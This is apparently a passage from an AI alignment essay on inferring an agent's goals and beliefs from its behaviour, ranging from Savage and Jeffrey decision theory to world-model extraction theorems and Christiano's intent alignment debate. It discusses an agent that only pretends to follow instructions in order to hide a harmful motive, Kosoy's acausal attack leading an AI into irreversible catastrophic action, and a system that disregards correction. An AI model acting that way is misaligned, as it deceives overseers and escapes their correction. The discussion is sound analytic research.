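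Under the behavioural version, a system that adapts too little appears to lack intentions that it has, and one that adapts for irrelevant reasons appears to have extra ones. If Bob hears that the insurer will pay anyway but goes ahead because he has already worked himself up to the crime, the test implies that he wasn't after the money. If he instead hears that Alice's car is going to the scrapyard and loses his nerve, the test implies that he meant to destroy the car.

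The behavioural test can still work if Bob makes small mistakes. With the original numbers, he would lose 40 by lighting the fire after the insurer has promised to pay, and 70 by calling it off because the car will be destroyed anyway. If his mistakes always leave him less than 40 worse off, the test gives the right answer about both the payment and the car. If the payment had been worth only 45, he would have gained only 5 from arson, and a Bob who makes mistakes of that size might not have lit the fire in the first place.

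Ward and colleagues argue that their equivalence result approximately applies to GPT-4, because it adapts fairly well across many tasks. They cite work showing that an approximately optimal agent must encode an approximate causal model of its environment. In the simulations in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), researchers could recover the causal structure with high accuracy even from agents whose choices were far from optimal. This supports the idea that imperfect systems have causal models, but it doesn't show how wrong a test could be about their intentions. The size of the error would depend on how much utility the system would lose by choosing badly in each test, and someone testing a language model doesn't know its utilities.

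## Separating what a system wants from what it knows

In the discussion of *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Martín Soto imagines a woman, Alice, who has spent her whole life in a room with a single button. People outside have told her that pressing it creates nice paintings, and over the years they have shown her exhaustive proof. They are lying, and pressing the button actually destroys nice paintings. Alice loves paintings, so she presses it regularly.

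If we measure her goals by scoring her choices in the actual environment, we infer that she wants to destroy paintings, because she keeps choosing the action that destroys them. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since every further press looks like more evidence for the wrong goal.

Soto sees two ways to repair the measure. In the first, the evaluator uses one prior for every agent and considers all the worlds Alice might be in, given what she has seen, instead of only the world she is actually in. Most people who receive overwhelming evidence that a button creates paintings probably do have one that does. On average, then, pressing the button produces paintings, so the evaluator attributes the right goal to Alice.

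An evaluator who relies on their own prior can misjudge agents who start from a different one. Suppose Carol, in the next room, sees the same proofs but has always believed that people who keep others in rooms lie to them. She loves paintings too, so she leaves her button alone. By the evaluator's prior, she is passing up an excellent chance to create paintings, so she looks either foolish or hostile to art, even though she is right about the button.

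The second repair is to judge each agent by its own prior, which gives the right answer for both women. But the evaluator must first find out what that prior is and which concepts the agent uses to describe the world. Soto calls this ontology identification and considers it the core problem. Behaviour is the obvious evidence, but it depends on both the agent's prior and its utility function.

### Three people who press the button

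Suppose that leaving the button alone is worth 0. Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to the button creating a painting and 0.1 to its destroying one, and she values these results at 1 and −1. Pressing is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Two other people would also value it at 0.8:

| Person | Probability that it creates | Probability that it destroys | Utility if it creates | Utility if it destroys |
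|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lover of paintings (Alice) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| Hater of paintings | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| Gambler | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | −1/9 |

The gambler thinks the button probably destroys paintings, but she values a new painting so much more than an old one that she presses it anyway.

New evidence distinguishes the lover from the hater. Suppose a scrap of burnt canvas blows under the door, an event 27 times as likely if the button destroys paintings as if it creates them. The lover's probability that it creates them falls to 0.25, so pressing is worth −0.5 to her and she stops. The hater becomes almost certain that it destroys them and keeps pressing.

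The gambler stops too, and no evidence about the button will ever separate her from the lover. Let $a$ be the probability of some piece of evidence if the button creates paintings, and $b$ its probability if the button destroys them. By Bayes's rule, the value of pressing after seeing the evidence is

$$\text{lover: } \frac{0.9a \times 1 - 0.1b \times 1}{0.9a + 0.1b}, \qquad \text{gambler: } \frac{0.1a \times 9 - 0.9b \times \tfrac{1}{9}}{0.1a + 0.9b}.$$

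Both numerators equal $0.9a - 0.1b$. The denominators differ but are always positive, so pressing is worth more than 0 either to both women or to neither. Both women stop pressing once the evidence is more than nine times as likely if the button destroys paintings.

The same trick works for any agent. We can multiply the probability of one state of the world by a positive number, divide every utility in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The agent's choices don't change, because they depend only on the products of probability and utility, which stay in the same proportions.

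Someone who only wants to predict Alice can ignore the difference between the lover and the gambler, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help her. Suppose an assistant has inspected the wiring and thinks that the button destroys paintings with probability 0.8. With the lover's utilities, pressing is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the assistant leaves the button alone. With the gambler's utilities, pressing is worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8/9, or about 1.71, so the assistant presses it.

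### What Savage's theorem assumes

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that appears to rule out this ambiguity. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, the agent ranks acts by their expected utility for some utility function and some probabilities. The probabilities are unique, and so is the utility function, apart from its zero point and unit.

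Bets show where the uniqueness comes from. Suppose a visitor offers each woman a choice of two bets. She wins a box of chocolates in the first if the button creates paintings, and in the second if it destroys them. The lover takes the first bet and the gambler takes the second. Since the prize is the same either way, each choice reveals which state the woman thinks more probable, regardless of how she values paintings.

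This works only if chocolates are worth the same in both states. Suppose instead that the gambler values everything nine times as much if the button creates paintings, and one ninth as much if it destroys them. Then the first bet is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 boxes to her and the second is worth 0.9/9 = 0.1, so she bets as the lover does. Savage's axioms don't exclude her. They require an agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, and she prefers chocolates to no chocolates in both, though more strongly in one.

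*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* states the missing assumption in terms of constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Savage's probabilities are unique only if every constant act also has the same utility in every state. People often violate this assumption. For example, money may be worth less to someone too ill to spend it, which makes it hard to infer a person's beliefs about their health from the insurance they buy.

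The beliefs an observer infers also depend on what the observer assumes has constant value. Suppose Alice is indifferent between receiving £100 if the button creates paintings and receiving £100 if it destroys them. An observer who treats the value of money as constant will infer that she thinks the two outcomes equally likely. But if the button creates paintings, they become plentiful, and £100 buys two instead of one. If two paintings are worth twice as much to her as one, an observer who treats the value of a painting as constant will infer that she gives the button only a one-third chance of creating them, which fits her choices equally well.

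An economist could describe the consequences more fully, replacing "£100" with "£100 while ill". But a constant act would then have to give someone £100 while ill even in states where they are healthy. *Context-dependent Utilities*, by Gaifman and Liu, offers a solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, they have shown that essentially Savage's result follows if there are just two distinct constant acts. That removes most of the strange acts, but the remaining two must still have the same utility in every state, or the gambler's trick works again.

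In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler let utility depend on events and accept that the probabilities are then not unique. They give an economic reason for selecting one set of probabilities as the agent's own, but the agent's choices are also consistent with other sets.

There may still be a fact about what the agent believes. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that different representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. This is easy to accept for a machine, since an engineer could store the lover's numbers in one robot and the gambler's in another, and both robots would press the button on the same occasions.

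### Jeffrey's theory

In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and each proposition has both a probability and a desirability. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. The agent therefore only has to compare things that it thinks could happen, and the theory doesn't need constant acts such as being ill while healthy. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theory's representation theorem.

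The price is that preferences fix even less. If $P$ and $\mathrm{des}$ represent an agent's preferences, so do

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(c\,\mathrm{des}(A) + d), \qquad \mathrm{des}'(A) = \frac{a\,\mathrm{des}(A) + b}{c\,\mathrm{des}(A) + d}.$$

The constants must satisfy $ad - bc > 0$. The factor $c\,\mathrm{des}(A) + d$ must be positive for every proposition with a positive probability, and it must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain. With $a = d = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, for example, two art collectors with these numbers have the same preferences:

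| What happens to the collection | First collector's probability | First collector's desirability | Second collector's probability | Second collector's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It grows | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| It stays the same | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It shrinks | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

The first collector thinks growth and shrinkage are equally likely and cares about them equally. The second thinks growth is three times as likely as shrinkage, but minds a loss three times as much as she welcomes a gain. They also rank every combination in the same order. For example, "it grows or stays the same" has a desirability of 0.33 for the first collector and 0.29 for the second, and both rank it between growing and staying the same.

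Learning doesn't separate them either. If both find out that the collection will change, they still rank growing and shrinking as they did before, because the original ranking already covered those possibilities.

The ambiguity disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit, because any value of $c$ other than 0 would then make the factor negative for some proposition. If an agent's desirabilities do have an upper or lower limit, a researcher needs evidence besides its preferences, such as its judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. With an AI system, using such judgements means trusting its reports about its beliefs.

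### When the agent may also reason badly

The lover, the hater and the gambler all choose the best action given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which serves as a utility function, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that affects how the person acts on what they want, such as false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. An observer who knows the person's full policy $\pi$ then looks for pairs $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

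There are far too many. Any reward function at all will fit if the planner ignores it and outputs $\pi$. Here are some pairs that fit everything Alice does:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| More paintings | Sensibly, given what people have told her |
| Fewer paintings | By choosing whatever a sensible lover of paintings would choose |
| Nothing | She just does what she does |
| To take exactly the actions she takes | By always taking the most rewarding action |
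| To avoid exactly the actions she takes | By always taking the least rewarding action |

Reversing both parts of the first pair gives the second. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so giving it the reversed reward function cancels the change, and $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$.

Further observation cannot help, because the observer already knows what Alice would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the helper's regret at least half of the maximum possible.

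#### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy and takes only a short instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table consist of the policy and a few short instructions, so they are about as simple as any pair can be.

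A sensible account of a real person needs much more information than the empty accounts do. For example, it would have to cover anchoring, a well-known bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects how much people will pay for something. It would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour one of the empty accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if computing time counts towards an explanation's complexity.

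They prove the claim about the simple pairs for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. For example, American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The conjecture is therefore plausible for humans, but it might be false for a simple AI system that really does maximise a short reward function.

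The reversed pair is a smaller problem than the empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that its complexity differs from the original's by at most a small constant. But if the two reversals add ten bits, a simplicity prior would make the original about 1,000 times as probable as the reversed pair. A sensible account of a person could be thousands of bits more complex than the empty pairs, which the same prior would then favour.

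#### Looking at the algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker player who has a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but her opponent is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. As with the lover and the hater of paintings, opposite goals and beliefs lead to the same action.

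Her algorithm could reveal whether she wants to win or lose. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer can tell these versions apart only by knowing that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and the variables inside a neural network have no labels.

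### Assumptions that restore the separation

Researchers can separate goals from beliefs and errors if they make a further assumption. One option is to give the agent probabilities that it accepts. Suppose an experimenter rewires Alice's button so that it creates paintings with probability $\alpha$ and destroys them otherwise, and tells her the value of $\alpha$. Evidence about the old wiring only updated her prior, but the new wiring makes her prior irrelevant. The lover will press if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. The gambler will press if $\alpha$ is above 1/82 (about 0.012), the point where $9\alpha = (1-\alpha)/9$, so the two behave differently when $\alpha$ is between these thresholds.

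The same method measures how much someone values ordinary things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a person prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they value a holiday in Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

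The method works only if the agent believes the stated chances. A gambler who divided the announced odds by 81 would again behave like the lover. If Alice finds out about the paintings, she will have more reason than most people to doubt what experimenters tell her.

Another option is to assume that the agent reasons well. Many methods for inferring rewards assume that people choose the best action, or at least are more likely to choose better actions. Kosoy's 2023 measure is similar, since it is based on finding a goal and a prior by which the policy does well. This assumption excludes reversed planners, but it can make a systematic error look like a goal, so that someone who always forgets their umbrella would appear to enjoy getting wet.

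Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that allows for particular errors, such as short-sighted planning, and infers them along with a person's preferences. Another project starts with a planner that makes only random errors and lets it adapt to fit systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they cannot come from observation alone. People make them all the time. For example, two strangers who watch a man push a door marked "pull" will agree that he wants to get through it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement must come from shared assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

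The same assumptions affect what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases fit two explanations: the buyers could be rational and the adverts gave them new goals, or their goals could be the same as before and the adverts overrode their judgement.

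A third option is to hold the goal fixed and look only for the beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe a triangle of problems in which any two parts can be used to work out the third:

| Known | Worked out | Name of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and world model | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
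| Policy and goal | World model | Extracting a world model |

Many goals can make the same policy best in a single environment, so inverse reinforcement learning generally requires seeing the best policy in several environments. Extracting a world model similarly requires several goals or several environments, and recent theorems specify which ones are enough.

### Competence under changes to the environment

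In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent's policy determines a causal model of its environment if the agent chooses well enough when that environment changes, knowing which change has occurred but without retraining.

The pizza drone shows how the proof works. Its utilities are 10 for a pizza in the yard, −100 for one in traffic and 0 for carrying it home. Let $q$ be the unknown probability that the highway is below. Researchers announce that with probability $\alpha$ they will put a yard there, and otherwise they will leave the place as it is. Dropping the pizza is then worth

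$$10 - 110q(1-\alpha).$$

If the drone carries the pizza home when $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and drops it when $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the two options must be equally good at 0.5. Solving the equation gives $q = 2/11$, or about 0.18. In the full proof, Richens and Everitt combine many pairs of changes in this way. Each point where the best action switches gives another equation, and from these equations they work out which variables affect which, and how strongly.

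The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The researchers know the utility function.
- The agent makes a single decision that is scored directly and does not alter the environment. The drone's choice qualifies if it cannot affect what is below, but steering through a city does not.
- The agent does well under every mixture of "local" changes, each of which alters a variable without reference to the others. These include changes to variables that the agent cannot see.
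- The best policy depends on the environment, so there is something to adapt to.

Even then, the result holds only for almost all environments. If a variable affects how widely the utility varies but not its average, changing it never alters the best decision, so nothing about it can be learned from the agent's decisions. Such cases require an exact numerical coincidence.

An imperfect agent reveals an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret when that regret is small. The model may also be missing weak causal links. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment with known effects on their diseases. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the diseases cause the symptoms. A doctor who can cope with only a few kinds of ward may know much less, and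 Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle only a few kinds of change to reveal only part of the model.

The theorem doesn't apply to the drone with the wrong map, because the proof requires regret in the actual environment to be small. This drone's regret is large, since it drops pizzas on the highway when it would do better to carry them home. If researchers used the same calculation anyway, the value of $q$ would describe what the drone's map shows, provided that the drone maximises the known utility function and believes the announced chances.

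### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues remove the restriction to a single decision. Their agent moves around a fixed environment and accepts different goals, which may involve long sequences of sub-goals. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth, $n$. For each goal, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a drone can land on a certain balcony in gusty wind 30% of the time. Researchers tell it to try 100 landings. It can meet its goal either by turning left first and then succeeding on at most $k$ landings, or by turning right first and then succeeding on more than $k$. Its first turn is a bet on which result is more likely. The best drone turns right for every $k$ up to 29 and left from 30 onwards, so the researchers can infer from the switch that the probability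 is about 0.3, without watching it land.

If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate from the policy, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the balcony, the bound gives these figures:

| Success rate compared with the best possible | Largest error at depth 101 | Largest error at depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
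| 100% | 0.065 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.205 | 0.020 |

A drone that fails most of the time can still reveal a good model if its goals are long enough. It may bet wrongly when $k$ is close to 30, where both bets have a fair chance of winning. But more than 50 successful landings would be extremely unlikely, so even a rather bad drone would not bet on that.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 attempts, the largest error at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. Even a perfect agent at that depth need not know whether an accident is a one-in-1,000 risk or practically impossible. Rare risks like this are often the ones safety researchers most want to know about.

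The result requires an agent that plans ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, no procedure can derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities from its policy. Such an agent can choose the better of two actions without knowing how well either works.

The researchers tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the proved bound gave no guarantee about the error in the extracted model. The average error was still low, and it shrank with depth at about the rate that the theorem gives for competent agents. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

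#### What the extracted model is

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table listing the right move for every history and every goal would also meet the conditions. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the model exists in the policy, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

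They also contrast their result with Savage's. One might use Savage's approach to fit a utility function and a world model to a policy that chooses at random, which shows nothing about what the agent has learned. Their result requires the agent to succeed in the actual environment, and an agent could hardly succeed at so many long tasks if its policy carried no information about that environment.

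This makes the theorem outcome-based, and Alice doesn't meet its conditions because her button doesn't do what she thinks. Richens and colleagues describe an intention-based version for agents like her. If an agent does well at every goal according to its own world model, the same algorithm returns that model, with the same bound on the error. The agent doesn't have to plan perfectly, but the researchers must assume that it has a world model and acts fairly consistently with it.

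The agent must also pursue the goals that researchers give it. Suppose they ask the woman who hates paintings to create one. She only pretends to comply, and presses the button because she thinks it will destroy a painting. Researchers who trust her to follow instructions conclude that she thinks the button creates paintings, so they mistake her bad motive for a belief. Researchers who want to know whether an AI system's harmful act was an honest error would need another way to rule out this kind of pretence.

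Pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with many changes to the environment. Suppose a fire alarm and a sprinkler always go off at the same time. An agent can plan perfectly in that building without knowing which one triggers the other, but it needs to know once somebody disconnects one of them.

### Extensions in 2026

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that see the full state of their environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, but it requires agents that act at random to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. This is because an agent that always tosses a fair coin between the two bets wins at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing about what it knows.

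Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose the drone must either land on the balcony in one attempt or fail three times in a row. With a 30% chance of landing, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.343, so the best drone chooses three failures. If the alternative is four failures in a row, its probability is only 0.24, so the drone chooses the landing. From these two choices, we can infer that the chance of landing is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

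The result for agents with limited senses is less impressive than it sounds because, as Cifuentes notes, it covers even an agent that cannot tell any two states apart. Such an agent can make the right first bet and then move at random until it has made all the attempts. It may achieve the goal without knowing it. This strategy works because the goals refer to hidden states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes suggests that a time penalty might also make the theorem false.

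*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes a different condition, requiring only that the agent's regret be low on average over a set of tests, each of which is again a bet. If one side wins with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, always choosing the wrong side loses 75% of the achievable success. An agent whose regret on such bets averages 3% can therefore choose the wrong side at most 4% of the time. But if the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, always choosing the wrong side loses only about 4%, so low regret shows very little about whether the agent knows which side is better.

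Nayebi proves that the memory of an agent with limited senses must distinguish histories whose futures differ enough to matter on the tests. The proof does not recover the hidden dynamics, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. The agent also need not distinguish anything that no test depends on. For example, a drone that only delivers pizzas may have no representation of whether the people below are asleep.

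Even a perfect model of what each action leads to does not always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose Alice has two buttons, and each produces a painting on half of all days. If she presses the first and nothing happens, the second would also have failed if the buttons work on the same days, but would have produced a painting if they work on opposite days. Nayebi shows that an agent's success at the tests generally cannot settle such questions. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention depends on what would happen in particular settings of the background variables, so applying it to an extracted model requires further assumptions about those variables.

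How much a policy reveals also depends on how many goals it covers. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that is optimal for one reward function. Its policy contains $n \log m$ bits of information about the environment, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the 2025 experiment, that is about 46 bits, while a full model of the environment could require 1,900 separate probabilities. Even a policy that is optimal for one task therefore reveals only a little about how its environment works.

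Real tests would give researchers less information than the 2024 theorem assumes. Researchers can see which action an agent chooses, but usually not the exact probability with which it chose that action, and they can run only a limited number of trials. Levine lists extending the theorem to a limited number of sampled actions as an open problem.

All these theorems also describe the world in variables that the researchers chose. The agent may divide it up differently, which is Soto's problem of ontology identification again. Levine points to work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must translate into each other. Without such a guarantee, researchers could extract a correct number and misread it. Suppose Alice uses "a new painting" to mean a picture somebody holds up to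 her window after she presses the button. Her probability of 0.9 may then be reasonable, and her only mistake is about what happens to the paintings she can't see.

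## Defining alignment by what the AI is trying to do

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later settled on the name intent alignment for this. If Alice were an AI pressing the button for someone who loves paintings, she would be aligned with that person under this definition.

He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, not realise that H would mind it, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant more about the world would make them better at the job without making them more aligned.

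In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano's definition uses what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading of "what H wants", which is "whatever H wants". On this reading, the assistant is trying to do what H wants but is mistaken about what that is. On the *de re* reading, "what H wants" means oranges, so the assistant isn't trying to do it.

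When the assistant learns about the oranges, it goes back to the shop if its aim is to do whatever H wants, but carries on buying apples if its aim is to buy apples.

The definition also applies when the assistant decides whether to ask H before buying. Suppose the right fruit is worth 10 to H, the wrong fruit is worth nothing, and being interrupted reduces that value by 2. An assistant that is 90% sure H wants apples should buy them without asking, since buying is worth 9 on average and asking is worth 8. If it is only 70% sure, it should ask. An assistant that overestimates its own certainty will ask too rarely, but Christiano would still call it aligned.

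Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory and AI safety, preferred an older usage in which "AI alignment" covers the whole problem of building advanced AI that leads to good outcomes. Christiano objected that this definition covers almost everything. Physics research that stopped an AI from accidentally causing a catastrophe in an experiment would count as alignment research, and so might any work that made an AI better at predicting the world. This is a good reason for researchers to have a narrower term, but the physics research would matter just as much to people who live with the AI.

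Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise. One can't infer an AI's motives from the objective its developers trained it on, just as one can't conclude that people want to maximise their number of descendants because evolution selected them for reproducing. "What H wants" is even harder to pin down. Dai pointed out that if H asks for help with a plan for working out his values, and the plan would lock him into a mistake, an AI could follow his wishes and harm him. Christiano replied that he uses "want" in an idealised sense that is hard to define, so an AI that noticed the flaw and kept quiet would be making a mistake.

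### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, read the definition as a way of dividing up the work. Researchers had often divided it into definition and optimisation, where they first define the behaviour they want, for example with a utility function, and then find a way to produce it. Christiano's definition suggests dividing it into motivation and competence instead, where researchers first build an AI that is trying to help and then make it good at helping.

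Suppose the pizza company's engineers write a utility function that rewards fast deliveries and forget to mention noise. If the drone maximises that function, a more capable drone will be louder whenever that saves time. A drone that is trying to do what the company wants doesn't know yet that the company cares about noise, but it has a reason to find out.

Shah gave several arguments for dividing the problem this way. He thought that an AI that is trying to help could still make mistakes but would be much less likely to cause human extinction, so most of the urgent work is on motivation. He could also easily imagine a person who sincerely tried to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals, let alone carry it out.

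He expected errors to do less damage, too. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it, so a slightly wrong utility function can lead to terrible results. But slightly imperfect motivation might not matter much, because an AI that mostly wants to help would accept correction. The division also lets people and the AI keep talking to each other. Years of modelling AI systems as maximisers of expected utility had produced many negative results and few positive ones.

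Shah listed the lack of any formalism and the small amount of existing work as drawbacks of this definition. Many researchers also expect any sufficiently intelligent system to behave like a maximiser of expected utility, in which case the old problems return. Shah didn't find this argument convincing. He accepted that the idea of motivation does not fit weak systems, since a program that recognises handwritten digits isn't trying to help anyone.

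Shah later added that intent alignment seems to generalise assistance games, a formal model in which an AI is uncertain about a person's reward function and learns about it by interacting with them. An AI that is trying to help should do this learning anyway, without researchers having to make the model's assumption that the person has a fixed reward function.

The weakest of these arguments is that incompetence causes only small problems. The damage from a mistake depends on what the system can do, and good motives don't limit that.

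### What ends up under competence

Dai thought the division useful but disagreed about which part was urgent. He considered it crucial to help people understand their own values and to protect those values from manipulation, and both tasks would fall under competence. An aligned AI might give people power faster than their moral judgement could develop, or sincerely offer them a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano conceded that a definition is a bad way to settle research priorities, and that he should not have described the excluded problems as much less urgent.

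Shah thought it would be easy to get a well-motivated AI to see that it should help people work out their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai replied that which actions count as irreversible and high-impact depends on a person's values. For example, some people think reducing suffering matters above all and expect space colonisation to spread it. To them, spending resources on anything except preventing colonisation could be an irreversible loss.

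Shah suggested that the AI could take on new kinds of action gradually, with cautious people deliberating at length before approving anything with large effects. This helps only if the deliberation goes well. Dai compared a human to a badly designed AI that has passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs. An AI that asks people about unfamiliar choices has to find questions they can safely handle, which takes competence as well as good motives.

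#### A human imitation with an oracle

Dai also doubted that researchers can solve the two parts separately and then combine the solutions. If the problem is instead split into definition and optimisation, a correct utility function would work in any safe maximiser, including a better one built later. But if researchers solved motivation by building a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help H, the imitation would be only as capable as that person, and there is no obvious way to transfer its motives to a more capable system.

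They might give the imitation an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. Suppose the imitation carelessly asks a question that causes the oracle to pursue a harmful goal, and the oracle destroys the world. Dai asked whether this would be a failure of motivation or of competence.

Shah first called it a failure of competence, because the imitation didn't want the world destroyed and didn't foresee what the oracle would do. Dai answered that once the oracle starts on the question, the combined system is no longer trying to do what H wants. He added that if safety researchers had worked out in advance which questions were safe, it would be very odd to say they had contributed nothing to solving the motivation problem.

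Shah then said that he had been thinking only of the imitation, which he considered aligned, and that the combined system had no single motivation. Christiano was more willing to apply his definition to the combined system. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when someone asks it such a question, and the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask one.

That answer makes alignment a property of a system in a situation, as Dai noticed, so it is unclear when the system itself could be called aligned. Whether it counts as aligned also depends on where one draws the boundary, as with the Go player who had a master behind him. Christiano defended his approach by arguing that the alternative division does no better. Even AIXI can devote much effort to things other than its reward, and he thought the AI systems people were likely to build would not divide neatly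 into a definition and an optimiser either.

The example weakens the claim that researchers can work on motivation first and competence later. If making an aligned system more capable can give it a harmful part, researchers have to check its motives again after every increase in capability.

### Alpha and Beta

Kosoy objected that a well-meaning system's mistakes can take the form of sophisticated, catastrophic plans. Suppose an AI called Alpha is trying to help its user but wrongly comes to believe that it is inside a simulation run by Beta, a malicious superintelligence. Some irreversible action would help the user in the simulated world, and the user would approve it there, but the same action would be a disaster in the real world.

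Kosoy calls this an acausal attack. Beta never has to interact with the real world, because the attack works entirely through Alpha's reasoning about what Beta might do.

Suppose the action is worth 1 to the user in the simulation and −100 in reality. Alpha will take it if it assigns the simulation a probability above 100/101, or about 0.99. If the simulation matches reality exactly up to that moment, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so nothing Alpha observes can change that probability, and its choice depends entirely on its prior.

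Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but said it would be surprising, especially in a system that researchers had trained to accept correction. If Alpha can predict that the user would forbid the action, it is hard to argue that Alpha is trying to do what the user wants. Kosoy answered that Alpha might predict that the user would say yes, because the user would do so in the world Alpha thinks it is in. The real user might also say yes after being manipulated.

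Kosoy's remedy is to restrict the prior so that it guarantees that some actions are safe in the short term, such as doing nothing or asking the user a limited kind of question. This would exclude any hypothesis that required Alpha to act without consulting the user. Shah asked why the same prior would not also make an intent-aligned system safe. Kosoy said that it would, but that the safety would then come entirely from the assumptions about the prior.

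Shah thought this was equally true of Kosoy's preferred guarantee, a subjective regret bound, which limits how far a system falls short as judged by the user's own values and beliefs. Kosoy accepted that the proof needs such assumptions. The proof is meant to show whether a given set of assumptions is enough, and other sciences have to establish whether they are realistic.

#### Being wrong about the user

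Kosoy also asked how to distinguish a system that is wrong about what the user wants from one that is pursuing something else. Suppose a system wrongly concludes that the person who always forgets their umbrella likes getting wet. If it then hides the umbrella, is it still trying to do what they want?

Kosoy argued that whether a system counts as aligned under this definition seems to depend on how someone interprets its algorithm, whereas its actual safety doesn't. Shah agreed, but thought an interpretation could still be good evidence about safety. He thought the answer depended on the details, but that a system with an entirely wrong idea of the user's goals probably isn't aligned. He was more confident that such a system would fail to accept correction.

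Asking how the system responds to a complaint would settle some of these cases. If the wet person protests and the system returns the umbrella, its error was like the one about the apples. If it takes the protest only as further evidence that people enjoy complaining, its aim no longer depends in any useful sense on what the person wants, even if its code still contains a variable called "user's goals". Many systems will fall between these two, giving a protest some weight but too little.

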